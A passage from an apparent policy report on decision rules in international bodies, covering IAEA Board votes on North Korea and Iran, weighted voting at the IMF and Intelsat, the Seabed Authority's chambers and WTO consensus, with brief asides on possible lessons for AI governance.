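The great powers have reserved seats on the IAEA's Board but no vetoes. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any region without one of the ten, which makes 13 in practice. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The designated seats are safer than those of the leading states on the International Civil Aviation Organization's Council, where Russia lost its seat in 2022. Russia has kept its seat on the IAEA's Board. But designated seats are not completely secure. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa because of apartheid,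 although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty adds

A country can join the IAEA without accepting any inspections. Its statute provides for inspections only where the Agency supplies help or governments request them. The wider duty to accept inspections comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has about 190 parties.

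| | IAEA statute | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Agency projects, and whatever governments submit | All nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons |
| Duty of the five recognised weapon states to accept inspection | None, unless they receive Agency help | None |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | The Agency may help any member | Parties have a right to it and promise to share it |
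| Response to a breach | The Board reports it to the Security Council | No procedure of its own |
| Leaving | Written notice | Three months' notice, with reasons |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, but all three belong to the IAEA. India and Pakistan can vote on other countries' compliance when they sit on its Board.

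The Board's majority can judge whether a state has kept its promises, but it cannot impose new ones. This became important after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Inspections had concentrated on sites that governments declared, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that they repeatedly missed secret ones. In 1997 the Board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to look for undeclared activity. Each country must still accept it separately, and Brazil and Egypt are among those that have not.

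### Majority findings and great-power enforcement

Under Article XII of the statute, the Board calls on a state to correct any breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also stop Agency assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. These penalties can hurt a country that wants help with its reactors, but are unlikely to stop one determined to have a bomb. Stronger measures require the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally.

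The IAEA statute kept roughly half of what Baruch had wanted. The Board can announce that a state has broken the rules even if a permanent member of the Security Council objects, but that member can still veto any action by the Council. The great powers could accept this more easily than Baruch's plan because a finding does not commit them to sanctions or war. They would also rarely face such a finding themselves, since they have few inspection duties to break.

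North Korea was an early test. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992, when inspectors found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. It refused them access to two further sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The Board found it in breach on 1 April by 28 votes to two, with China and Libya against and four abstentions. China had no veto on the Board, but its veto in the Security Council limited what the Council could do. The Council adopted only a mild resolution urging North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained.

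North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT, but the dispute continued. In June 1994 the Board cut off all Agency assistance except medical projects, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later. It remained a party to the NPT, so it still had to accept inspections. A deal with the United States kept some inspectors in the country until December 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month, and in February 2003 the Board again reported it to the Council, by 31 votes to none with two abstentions. The Council then adopted no resolution on North Korea until the country tested missiles in July 2006, and imposed broader sanctions after its first nuclear test that October. Even a nearly unanimous Board could not make the Council act, or make North Korea give up a programme it valued more than membership.

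### The votes on Iran

The Board has voted on Iran many times. These are the most important recorded votes.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran is in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must account for its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
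| September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002. Iran suspended its most sensitive work during talks with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed part of it in August 2005. When the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance that September, only Venezuela voted against the resolution, while Russia and China abstained. Under the statute, the Board "shall report" a breach, but the resolution left the timing open, which gave Iran a few more months to negotiate.

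In February 2006, Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Security Council, after the other permanent members agreed that the Council would wait at least another month before acting. Iran responded by ending its voluntary cooperation with the Additional Protocol and resuming enrichment. The Council then ordered Iran to stop enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted the sanctions, but they returned in September 2025.

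The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain to the Agency's satisfaction. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the vote probably didn't cause it, but Iran accused the Agency of providing a pretext. Iran suspended cooperation and has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Before the attacks, it had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The Agency does not know how much of this uranium survived.

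A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the Board again demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not involve the Security Council (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). On 9 September it reported Iran to the Council, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia, China and Niger opposed the move, and the veto makes Council action unlikely. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed the American draft on monitoring the sanctions.

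They could not keep Iran off the Council's agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In June they had objected to holding a meeting on Iran and lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions, the United Nations reported. The Council also met on 27 October to discuss the Board's report, though Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic. In November Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

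The vote counts give a rough idea of how the resolutions would have fared under other voting rules. All five would have passed with two thirds of the votes cast, because few states voted against them. If the rule had required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 report would have passed, and the September 2026 report would have failed by one vote. If the permanent members had had a veto on the Board, the 2005 and 2006 resolutions would still have passed, but Russia and China would have defeated the other three, and a consensus rule would have blocked all five.

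These comparisons assume that governments would have voted the same way under any rule, which is doubtful. A government risks little by abstaining when a resolution will pass anyway, and some of the abstainers might have supported it if their votes had been needed. Abstaining still helps a small state that wants to offend neither Iran nor the United States.

The finding had much more effect in 2006 than in 2026. The Board's voting rule was the same both times, but Russia and China were willing to support sanctions in 2006 and are not now. No voting rule could have given inspectors safe access during a war or forced Iran to admit them afterwards.

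### The American walkout of 1982

In June 1981 Israel had destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, another inspected country, and many members wanted to punish it. At the General Conference in September 1982, a proposal to suspend Israel's rights fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Israel's opponents then challenged its delegation's credentials, which needed only a simple majority, and won by 41 votes to 39.

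After Israel's opponents bypassed the two-thirds threshold that had protected it, the American delegation walked out. The United States suspended its participation and its payments, which made up about a quarter of the budget. It returned in early 1983, after the Director General confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

The United States stayed away from the IAEA for several months after losing a vote, even though the vote concerned an ally and had no effect on US nuclear activities. It could probably tolerate majority voting in the agency only because other members seldom used their votes against its important interests. Its money also gave it influence beyond its single vote.

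### What small states get

Most of the Agency's members have no nuclear power plants, and many join for practical help. The technical cooperation programme supports projects in about 150 countries and territories, including cancer treatment, water management and pest control. Tsetse flies spread a disease that kills cattle, and in the 1990s the programme helped Tanzania eliminate them from the main island of Zanzibar by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

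The statute requires the Board to consider the special needs of poorer regions and forbids political conditions on assistance if they conflict with the statute. Members can receive help without joining the NPT, as India and Pakistan do. Technical cooperation therefore better explains why states join the Agency than why they accept inspections of all their nuclear material. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests sharing safe applications of AI as a similar incentive. One weakness of the Agency's technical cooperation programme is that it depends mainly on voluntary contributions, while members must pay for inspections through the regular budget. Developing countries have long complained that this leaves the part they value most with the least certain funding.

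Small states also gain assurance about their neighbours. Argentina and Brazil had secretive enrichment programmes in the 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint body to inspect each other's sites and agreed to let the IAEA inspect them too. Each could then give up the option of a bomb with less fear that the other was building one. A country benefits from inspections of its neighbour even if it stays out of the Agency, but the neighbour may refuse inspections unless both countries accept them.

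Countries without nuclear weapons have complained from the start that the weapon states escape comparable inspection. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while American and British competitors faced no inspections. The United States and Britain responded by offering to open civil sites to inspectors. All five recognised weapon states now have voluntary inspection agreements, but they choose which sites to offer, the Agency inspects only a few of those sites, and weapons programmes are excluded.

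Small states could not correct this by winning a vote on the Board, because the exemption is in the NPT. Most accepted the unequal treaty anyway because they wanted to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb, and many also depended on American or Soviet protection or on imported nuclear technology. In return, the treaty commits the weapon states to negotiate on disarmament, though it sets no deadline.

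### Enlarging the Board

African countries did badly in the early Board elections. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats to improve the representation of Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but elected no African member at the same session. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote. The one-state, one-vote rule had not protected African countries because other regions had enough votes to elect whomever they liked. Later amendments gave Africa a fixed number of seats.

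| Year approved | Seats | Year in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 (original statute) | 23 | 1957 |
| 1961 | 25 | 1963 |
| 1970 | 34 | 1973 |
| 1984 | 35 | 1990 |
| 1999 | 43 | Not in force |

The 1984 change made room for China, which had just joined. The 1999 amendment would add five designated seats and three elected ones. Two thirds of the members must accept it, so the target rises as the Agency grows, and it went from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. By then, 68 members had accepted the amendment. The target has risen by about four every three years since 2007, while lately about one member a year has accepted. The International Civil Aviation Organization avoided this problem by fixing in advance the number of ratifications needed for its latest enlargement.

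The amendment also requires a list assigning every member to a region, which 90% of those voting in both the Board and the General Conference must approve. Arab states had pressed for safeguards of this kind because they did not want Israel placed in their group. Arab states and their allies can therefore block the list, and no official list exists. For now, regional groups decide whom to admit, and a state without a group cannot win an elected seat.

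Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join a regional group in the IAEA. Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, it announced it would compete for the Far East group's seat, which the Philippines expected to receive. After intensive talks, the group agreed to admit both Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected by November, and Kazakhstan joined.

Mayhew finds that developing countries have usually pushed for a larger and more open Board, while developed countries resisted or delayed. But resistance from powerful states cannot fully explain why the amendment has stalled, since most of the twelve members that still have no regional group have not accepted the amendment either.

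## Weighted votes and voting by groups, 1944 to 1994

The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, but gives them only one vote each. Governments that provide most of a body's money have often wanted more than one vote. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the satellite consortium Intelsat, they received more votes than other members. Developing countries rejected this at the International Seabed Authority, the deep-sea mining regulator, so negotiators settled on voting by groups of states, called chambers. The United States joined the IMF and Intelsat but never became a full member of the Authority, though this does not necessarily mean that great powers insist on weighted votes.

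### How the IMF counts votes

The IMF, which 44 governments designed at Bretton Woods in 1944, lends to countries running short of foreign currency. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and roughly how much it can borrow. Governments bargain over the size of the quotas, starting from a formula in which GDP counts for half and the rest depends on the country's trade and capital flows and its reserves.

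Each IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. According to the IMF, a 2008 reform fixed basic votes at 5.502% of the total. Each member now has about 1,450 of them. The American quota of 83 billion SDRs adds 830,000 votes, while Tuvalu's quota of 2.5 million adds 25. Basic votes raise Tuvalu's share of the total more than fiftyfold, but only to 0.03%, and they lower the American share from 17.4% to 16.5%.

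The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11% of all votes at the start. Quotas then grew many times over while the 250 stayed the same, so small states lost most of the protection that basic votes gave them, without anyone voting to remove it. By the time of the 2008 reform, basic votes made up only about 2% of the total.

### The 85% rule

Most IMF decisions, including those on loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. The 85% threshold for amending the founding treaty also applies to changing quotas, creating new SDRs and selling the Fund's gold. The United States has 831,401 votes out of about 5.04 million, or 16.5%, which leaves all the other members together 1.5 points short of the threshold. Japan and China have about 6% each, so neither can block these decisions alone. The EU's 27 members together have about a quarter of the votes, enough to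 block them.

The treaty does not name the United States, so in principle this veto is easier to lose than one in the UN Security Council. It would disappear if the American share fell to 15%. But the main way to reduce that share is to change the quotas, which also requires 85% of the votes. Members have also moved the threshold in America's favour. Amendments originally needed 80% of the votes, when the United States had about a third. In 1978, with the American share close to 20%, members raised the threshold to 85%.

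Small states can together block treaty amendments too. Three fifths of the members must accept an amendment, so any 77 of the IMF's 191 members can defeat one, however few votes they hold. Small states cannot block decisions on loans this way, though those decisions matter more to most of them.

### Intelsat's interim rule

In the early 1960s the United States was the only Western country that could launch communications satellites, but it needed foreign partners as customers, even if it did not need their engineers. An international call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and in most of Europe state telephone monopolies decided whether to build one. Forethought is therefore only half right to conclude that the United States could have set up a global system alone but gave up some control for the good publicity of an international one.

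In August 1964, governments signed an interim agreement on a jointly owned communications satellite system, which became known as Intelsat. Each participant's quota set its share of the costs and its votes. The table groups the original quotas listed in *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965).

| Participant | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
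| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

A simple majority would have let the United States decide everything. But 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, launches and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. If the governing committee could not agree within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 votes for some of these decisions, mainly those needed to get the first satellites working. The full text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

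| Decision | Votes needed | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 listed kinds | 73.5 | The United States alone, or the Europeans together |
| Some of these after 60 days | 69.5 | The United States alone, or the Europeans with Canada, Australia or Japan |
| Everything else | A majority of votes cast | The United States alone |

Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes. During the first 60 days, the United States also needed at least four European votes. After that, it could go ahead without any European support if all three countries backed it. European governments could therefore force a negotiation but could not hold up the system indefinitely. Even to delay it, they had to be nearly united, because Britain, France and West Germany had 20.6 votes and needed at least four more European states to exceed 26.5.

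The interim agreement protected the American position better than the European one as membership grew. Newcomers could receive up to 17% of the quotas, and existing members' quotas shrank in proportion. The United States would therefore keep at least 61 × 0.83 = 50.6%, a majority. But once newcomers held about 4.4%, the Europeans could no longer block a decision alone, because the United States could get the 12.5 votes it needed from other countries.

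### The permanent Intelsat agreement

European governments disliked that an American company, Comsat, was both Intelsat's largest owner and its manager, and that American firms won most of the contracts. They had accepted the interim agreement partly because it was temporary and required a conference on permanent terms. The conference opened in Washington in February 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, with around 70 parties. Its text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

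The new agreement created an Assembly with one vote per state, but left the main business decisions to a Board of Governors with weighted votes. Votes on the Board depended on how much each member used the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40% of them. Decisions of substance needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they had.

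With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop a decision from passing the first way but not the second. On a board of 24, for example, 21 governors could outvote the United States and two allies. The United States now needed three allies to block a decision, whereas before it had needed none. The Europeans had removed the American veto without giving every state an equal say, and the United States stayed in Intelsat. This history makes Intelsat an attractive model to some designers of an international AI project.

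### American objections to the Seabed Authority

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority would license companies to mine it and have its own mining company, the Enterprise. The Authority's Council would have 36 members with one vote each, and substantive decisions would need a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject.

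President Reagan refused to sign the convention in July 1982, saying the decision-making process would not give the United States a role that fairly reflected its interests. He also objected to much of what the Authority would be allowed to do. The original terms tied total production to growth in the world's nickel consumption and capped each project at 46,500 tonnes of nickel a year (International Seabed Authority, 2025). Mining companies would have had to share their technology, and governments would have had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. After a review conference, three quarters of the parties could have imposed amendments on the rest. The United States could have lost money under these terms even with a larger vote, unless that vote was large enough to block them.

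By 1994 the convention had enough ratifications to take effect that November, but the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) pointed out that almost all were from developing countries. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had little money and few miners to regulate, and those states would have had no say in its rules. Both sides therefore had reason to settle. Australia's delegate told the UN General Assembly (1994) that the resulting agreement would create "the conditions for universal participation".

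### The chambers

The 1994 agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted that July, dropped the production limits, the compulsory technology transfer and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also removed the special procedure for imposing amendments. The Council kept 36 members with one vote each but gained four chambers, any of which can block most substantive decisions by majority vote. Consumers, investors and exporters each have a chamber with four seats, so any three investors can stop a decision that the other 33 members support. The fourth chamber contains the developing countries among the remaining 24 members.

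Negotiators also designed a Council seat for the United States without naming the country. One of the four seats in the consumer chamber is reserved for the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, if that state wants it. The United States would need two allies in that chamber to block a decision.

It would have more power on some questions. The Council can adopt mining rules or a plan for sharing revenue only by consensus. As long as the Authority depends on members' contributions, the five largest contributors also have seats on its Finance Committee. The committee decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a recommendation on the budget.

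The rules for approving individual mines favour the miners. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a mine, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investors could save the project by voting for it. If the Council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the mine goes ahead.

### Did the voting rule keep the United States out?

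The US government's actions are hard to reconcile with Forethought's claim that the United States wanted weighted voting and refused to join without it. Its 1970 draft treaty proposed a form of chamber voting, in which Council decisions needed separate majorities among the leading industrial states and among the other members. It signed the 1994 agreement, which President Clinton sent to the Senate with the convention that October. The United States was also a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998, when the agreement's time limit on provisional membership ran out.

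The Senate has never held a floor vote on the convention. Jesse Helms, who chaired its Foreign Relations Committee from 1995 to 2001, opposed the convention and held no hearings on it. The committee approved it by 19 to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but Senate leaders did not bring it to a vote. In 2012, 34 senators declared that they opposed it, just enough to deny it the required two thirds.

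These opponents objected mainly to the loss of sovereignty, to binding dispute settlement and to paying an international body part of the revenue from oil and gas far offshore. Some critics also complained that other countries could outvote the United States. But few of them asked for a larger American vote in the Authority, and a larger vote would not have met most of their objections. The decision rules were an important reason for the United States' refusal in 1982, but they explain little of its absence since 1994. Germany, Britain, Japan, China and Russia all joined under the revised terms, although none had a veto over most decisions.

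### Mining outside the Authority

The United States has a good outside option, at least on paper. A 1980 law lets the government license American companies to mine in international waters, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up the permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. The company already held exploration contracts from the Authority under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga.

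Nauru, with about 12,000 people, had tried to get mining started through the Authority. In 2021 it used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gives the Council two years to complete the mining rules once a member state asks for them. The clause let a small state force the question onto the Council's agenda, but the deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules, because the Council could adopt them only by consensus and its members disagreed about whether mining should begin at all.

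US regulators certified The Metals Company's exploration application in 2026, and conservation groups sued over the lack of public consultation (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies have applied too, and the areas claimed under American law now rival the Authority's licences in size (The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, 2026). The exploration leases Tomassoni described in November are separate because they cover US federal waters, where the Authority has no power (*Trump Administration Awards First-Ever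 Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

An American permit may be worth less than it seems, because the convention forbids its parties to recognise claims to the international seabed made outside the Authority. Those parties include most of the countries where a miner might process or sell the metal. If they enforce the rule, miners with American permits will have a limited market. If they do not, other governments may follow the American example, and membership of the Authority will lose much of its value.

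### Who accepted unequal votes

Small states have joined bodies with weighted voting in large numbers when they wanted something from them. Every UN member except Cuba, Monaco and North Korea belongs to the IMF, and a country must be an IMF member to join the World Bank. Developing countries have long complained that they have too few votes and that loan conditions are too strict, but very few have left.

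Satellite organizations allow an unusually direct comparison of voting rules. In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight allies founded Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat and gave each member one vote. Few states outside the Soviet bloc joined in the following years, while Intelsat grew to more than 100 members. Cold War alliances explain part of the difference, but non-aligned countries such as India and Indonesia also chose Intelsat, probably because it connected them to more of the places they wanted to call.

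A large share of the votes does not guarantee that a great power will join. The negotiators at Bretton Woods gave the Soviet Union the third-largest IMF quota, but it never ratified the agreement. It was reluctant to report its gold reserves and other economic data, and more votes would not have removed that requirement.

### When power shifts

The IMF has adapted slowly to China's rise. In 2010 its members agreed to double total quotas and move more than 6% of quota shares to emerging economies and other under-represented members. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explained that the changes would not increase total American financial commitments and would leave the American veto intact. Congress still took until December 2015 to approve them. The changes raised China's share of quotas from 4.0% to 6.4%, far below its share of the world economy. In 2023 members agreed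 to a further increase in total quotas that left all the shares unchanged.

China meanwhile founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016. China has about 26% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75%, so it gave itself a veto without naming it in the rules, like the one the United States has in the IMF. Britain and the Netherlands joined anyway, with about 3% and 1% of the votes, according to Forethought. The delay at the IMF was one of China's reasons for founding the bank, and it helped China argue that the existing institutions would not make room for it.

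Intelsat avoided this problem because its permanent agreement recalculated votes from each member's use of the satellites. As other countries made more calls, the American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s without a new treaty or a vote in Congress. Adjusting votes was easier than at the IMF because members could measure use objectively and paid in proportion to it. But the United States became less attached to Intelsat. In 1984 President Reagan cleared the way for private American competitors, and in 2001 the members turned Intelsat's satellite business into a private company.

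The Seabed Authority reallocates some seats as economies change, but not others. Members choose the consumer and investor states using recent figures, so China could take a consumer seat as its demand for metals grew. The seat intended for the United States is reserved for the state that had the largest economy on 16 November 1994, so it would remain America's even if China's economy became the largest. For now it goes to another consumer, because the United States is not a party and cannot claim it.

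## Consensus in world trade, 1947 to 2026

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets the rules for most international trade. Each of its 166 members has one vote, but they almost always decide by consensus instead. In principle, this lets Vanuatu stop a proposal that the United States, China and the European Union all support. The United States insisted on weighted votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1944, but less than two years later it proposed equal votes for trade.

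### Why the United States wanted equal votes

The United States proposed an International Trade Organization (ITO) to work alongside the IMF and the World Bank. Britain wanted to weight votes by trade, national income and population. Kaya (2015), in *Designing the Multilateral Trading System*, used State Department files to work out why American officials disagreed. The ITO would have no money to lend, and it would mostly make recommendations that governments had to carry out themselves, so outvoting a country would not lower its tariffs. The officials also expected alliances to shift from one subject to the next, whereas in the IMF lenders and borrowers would always be on opposite sides. They also disliked the British plan because it gave each member the same number of basic votes in addition to its weighted ones, which would have given the British Empire's many members a large combined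 share.

The United States wavered in 1947, when other governments won more freedom to restrict imports if they ran short of foreign currency. American officials feared that a majority in the ITO would approve such restrictions on American goods, so they proposed using the IMF's voting weights for these decisions. They dropped the proposal in December. By then they were securing a rule requiring the ITO to accept the IMF's findings on such matters, and the United States already had the largest vote in the IMF.

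The US Congress never approved the International Trade Organization (ITO). That left in place the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a stopgap that 23 governments had signed in October 1947 to cut tariffs. Each government had one vote, and a majority of the votes cast decided most questions.

### From votes to consensus

The GATT's text mentioned voting but never consensus (Ehlermann and Ehring, 2005, *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization*). But its members soon stopped voting on most things. A 1953 report observed that the chairman usually took "the sense of the meeting" instead of holding a vote (Footer, 1997, *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making*). In 1958 Switzerland began to take part without full voting rights, and the members thought this hardly mattered. By the 1960s they voted only on admitting new members and on waivers, which release a country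 from an obligation.

The practice of consensus in the GATT began too early to be explained entirely by rich countries' prospect of being outvoted by former colonies. Footer notes that the GATT of the early 1950s had few members, most of them industrial countries with similar interests. The prospect of being outvoted may also have contributed, since Lockwood Payton argues that states in the voting minority generally push for consensus.

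Decolonisation better explains why consensus lasted. Developing countries became the majority in the 1960s and used their votes in the United Nations to demand a new economic order. In the GATT, they accepted exemptions and lower tariffs on their exports rather than trying to revive voting, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* (2021), which reviews a history by the legal scholar Claerwen O'Hara. A majority vote could not have forced the United States to buy more from them.

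*A framework for WTO reform* (Pauwelyn, 2026) links the shift from majority voting to consensus with stricter trade rules. The early GATT had flexible rules and no binding way to settle disputes, so members could tolerate majority voting. As the rules became harder to escape, governments wanted more control over their content.

### The rules of 1994

In April 1994 governments signed the Marrakesh Agreement, which replaced the GATT's loose arrangements with the WTO from January 1995. The main rule, set out in the WTO's *Article IX Decision-Making*, is that members continue to decide by consensus and, if they cannot reach it, vote with one vote each. China's AI organisation also combines consensus with a voting fallback. Naidu's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) sets out most of the special voting thresholds.

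| Decision | Agreement needed if there is no consensus |
|---|---|
| Most decisions | A majority of votes cast |
| Admitting a member | Two thirds of members, now 111 |
| Waiving an obligation | Three quarters of members, now 125 |
| Adopting a binding interpretation of the rules | Three quarters of members |
| Sending an amendment to members for acceptance | Two thirds of members |
| Bringing most amendments into force | Acceptance by two thirds, binding only those that accept |
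| Changing the consensus rule or the amendment rules | Acceptance by every member |
| Adding an agreement among only some members | No vote possible |
| Appointing appeal judges | No vote possible |

WTO members voted to admit Ecuador in 1995, but that November they agreed to seek consensus on admissions and waivers too. They have avoided votes even when one side would clearly have won. In October 2020 the United States alone opposed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria as the next director-general. The selection procedure allowed a vote as a last resort, but the other members waited more than three months until a new American president dropped the objection.

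The same thing happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. More than 100 governments supported a waiver of patent rules for vaccines and treatments, but the EU, Britain and Switzerland resisted it. A post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog described this as a natural case for a vote, but also gave a reason for developing countries to hesitate. The larger ones had learned to use consensus to block demands from rich countries, and a successful vote would have set a precedent for outvoting these developing countries later. In June 2022 members agreed by consensus on a much narrower measure for vaccines.

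### Unequal power behind equal votes

The best-known critique of WTO consensus is Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2003), which calls it "organized hypocrisy". If governments treated each other's right to object as equal, every agreement would leave everyone better off, with roughly balanced gains. Steinberg finds that trade talks usually opened this way but closed with the United States and the European Community using the size of their markets to get what they wanted. Their advantage came at the stage that mattered most, because binding law emerges only at the end of a round.

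A government with a large market can offer or withhold access to it. Costa Rica needs American buyers far more than the United States needs Costa Rican ones. The biggest traders also write most of the early drafts and negotiate them in small "Green Room" meetings, named after a room at the organisation's Geneva headquarters. Other members often see the result late, when objecting would block a package that also contains things they want. According to Footer, these private talks usually leave no record.

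Members need resources to use their right to object, because only a member present at the meeting can break a consensus, and some of the smallest have no permanent office in Geneva. Steinberg thinks powerful states keep the consensus rule partly because drafters learn from a government's objections what it might accept.

In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ran from 1986 to 1994, the United States and the European Community wanted new rules on patents, services and investment, which many developing countries opposed. Most new agreements from the previous round had bound only the countries that signed them, and most developing countries had not signed. In 1990 American negotiators therefore planned what some of them privately called "the power play", and the Community agreed to support it.

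The United States and the European Community would put the agreements into a single treaty and require members of the new organisation to accept nearly all of them. They would then withdraw from the old GATT. A country that refused the new treaty would lose its right to the low tariffs that the two largest markets had promised under GATT.

A developing country could still refuse to sign, but this would no longer preserve the GATT as it was, because the United States and the European Community could leave it. India, for example, had granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves. After joining the WTO, it had to introduce full medicine patents by 2005.

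Developing countries gained in return, because rich countries agreed to phase out their quotas on imported clothing and textiles, and all members accepted binding settlement of disputes. Steinberg presents strong evidence that the bargain was unequal. It is harder to say whether a particular country ended up worse off than under the old GATT, because that depends on how much it valued the new protections.

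### When small states can block

In 2001 an African-led coalition obtained a declaration that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. Developing countries have also blocked many proposals. At the 2003 ministerial conference in Cancún, many refused to negotiate on investment, competition policy and government purchasing. The talks collapsed, and members dropped all three subjects from the round the next year.

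These governments acted in large groups. A small state usually finds it harder to hold out alone. In December 2013 Cuba, with three allies, threatened to block a global deal on customs procedures because the text did not criticise the American embargo. It gave way within hours in return for a mild sentence about non-discrimination. The following July, India held up the same deal until November, when the United States agreed that other members would not bring cases against India's subsidised food stocks while they looked for a permanent solution. Ehlermann and Ehring note that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto.

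Georgia is an exception. It was already a WTO member when Russia was trying to join, and the two countries had fought a war in 2008. Georgia withheld its consent until November 2011, when Russia accepted international monitoring of trade through two breakaway Georgian regions. Two thirds of the members could have admitted Russia without Georgia's consent, but they preferred to press both countries to settle. Georgia had an advantage that Cuba lacked, because Russia wanted membership and only the existing members could grant it.

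### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

Under the GATT, a panel of experts heard complaints about broken trade rules, but its ruling took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it by objecting. Footer lists several important rulings that governments blocked, including ones against American tax breaks for exporters and European restrictions on bananas. In 1982 the European Community briefly supported "consensus minus two", which would have excluded the two parties to the dispute from the decision, much as the League of Nations did under Article 15. But it then defended the right to block.

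The founders of the WTO reversed the consensus rule, so a ruling now stands unless every member present agrees to reject it. This has never happened, because the winner would have to agree too. The same reverse consensus applies to setting up a panel and to authorising sanctions against a country that does not comply.

This gave small states a new remedy. Costa Rica challenged an American quota on its underwear exports and won in 1997, and the United States let the quota expire. Antigua and Barbuda also won its case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 an arbitrator ruled that it could ask to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. The members authorised this in January 2013, but the United States kept the restrictions. Reverse consensus can get a small state a ruling, but the state has little leverage if a large one ignores the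 ruling.

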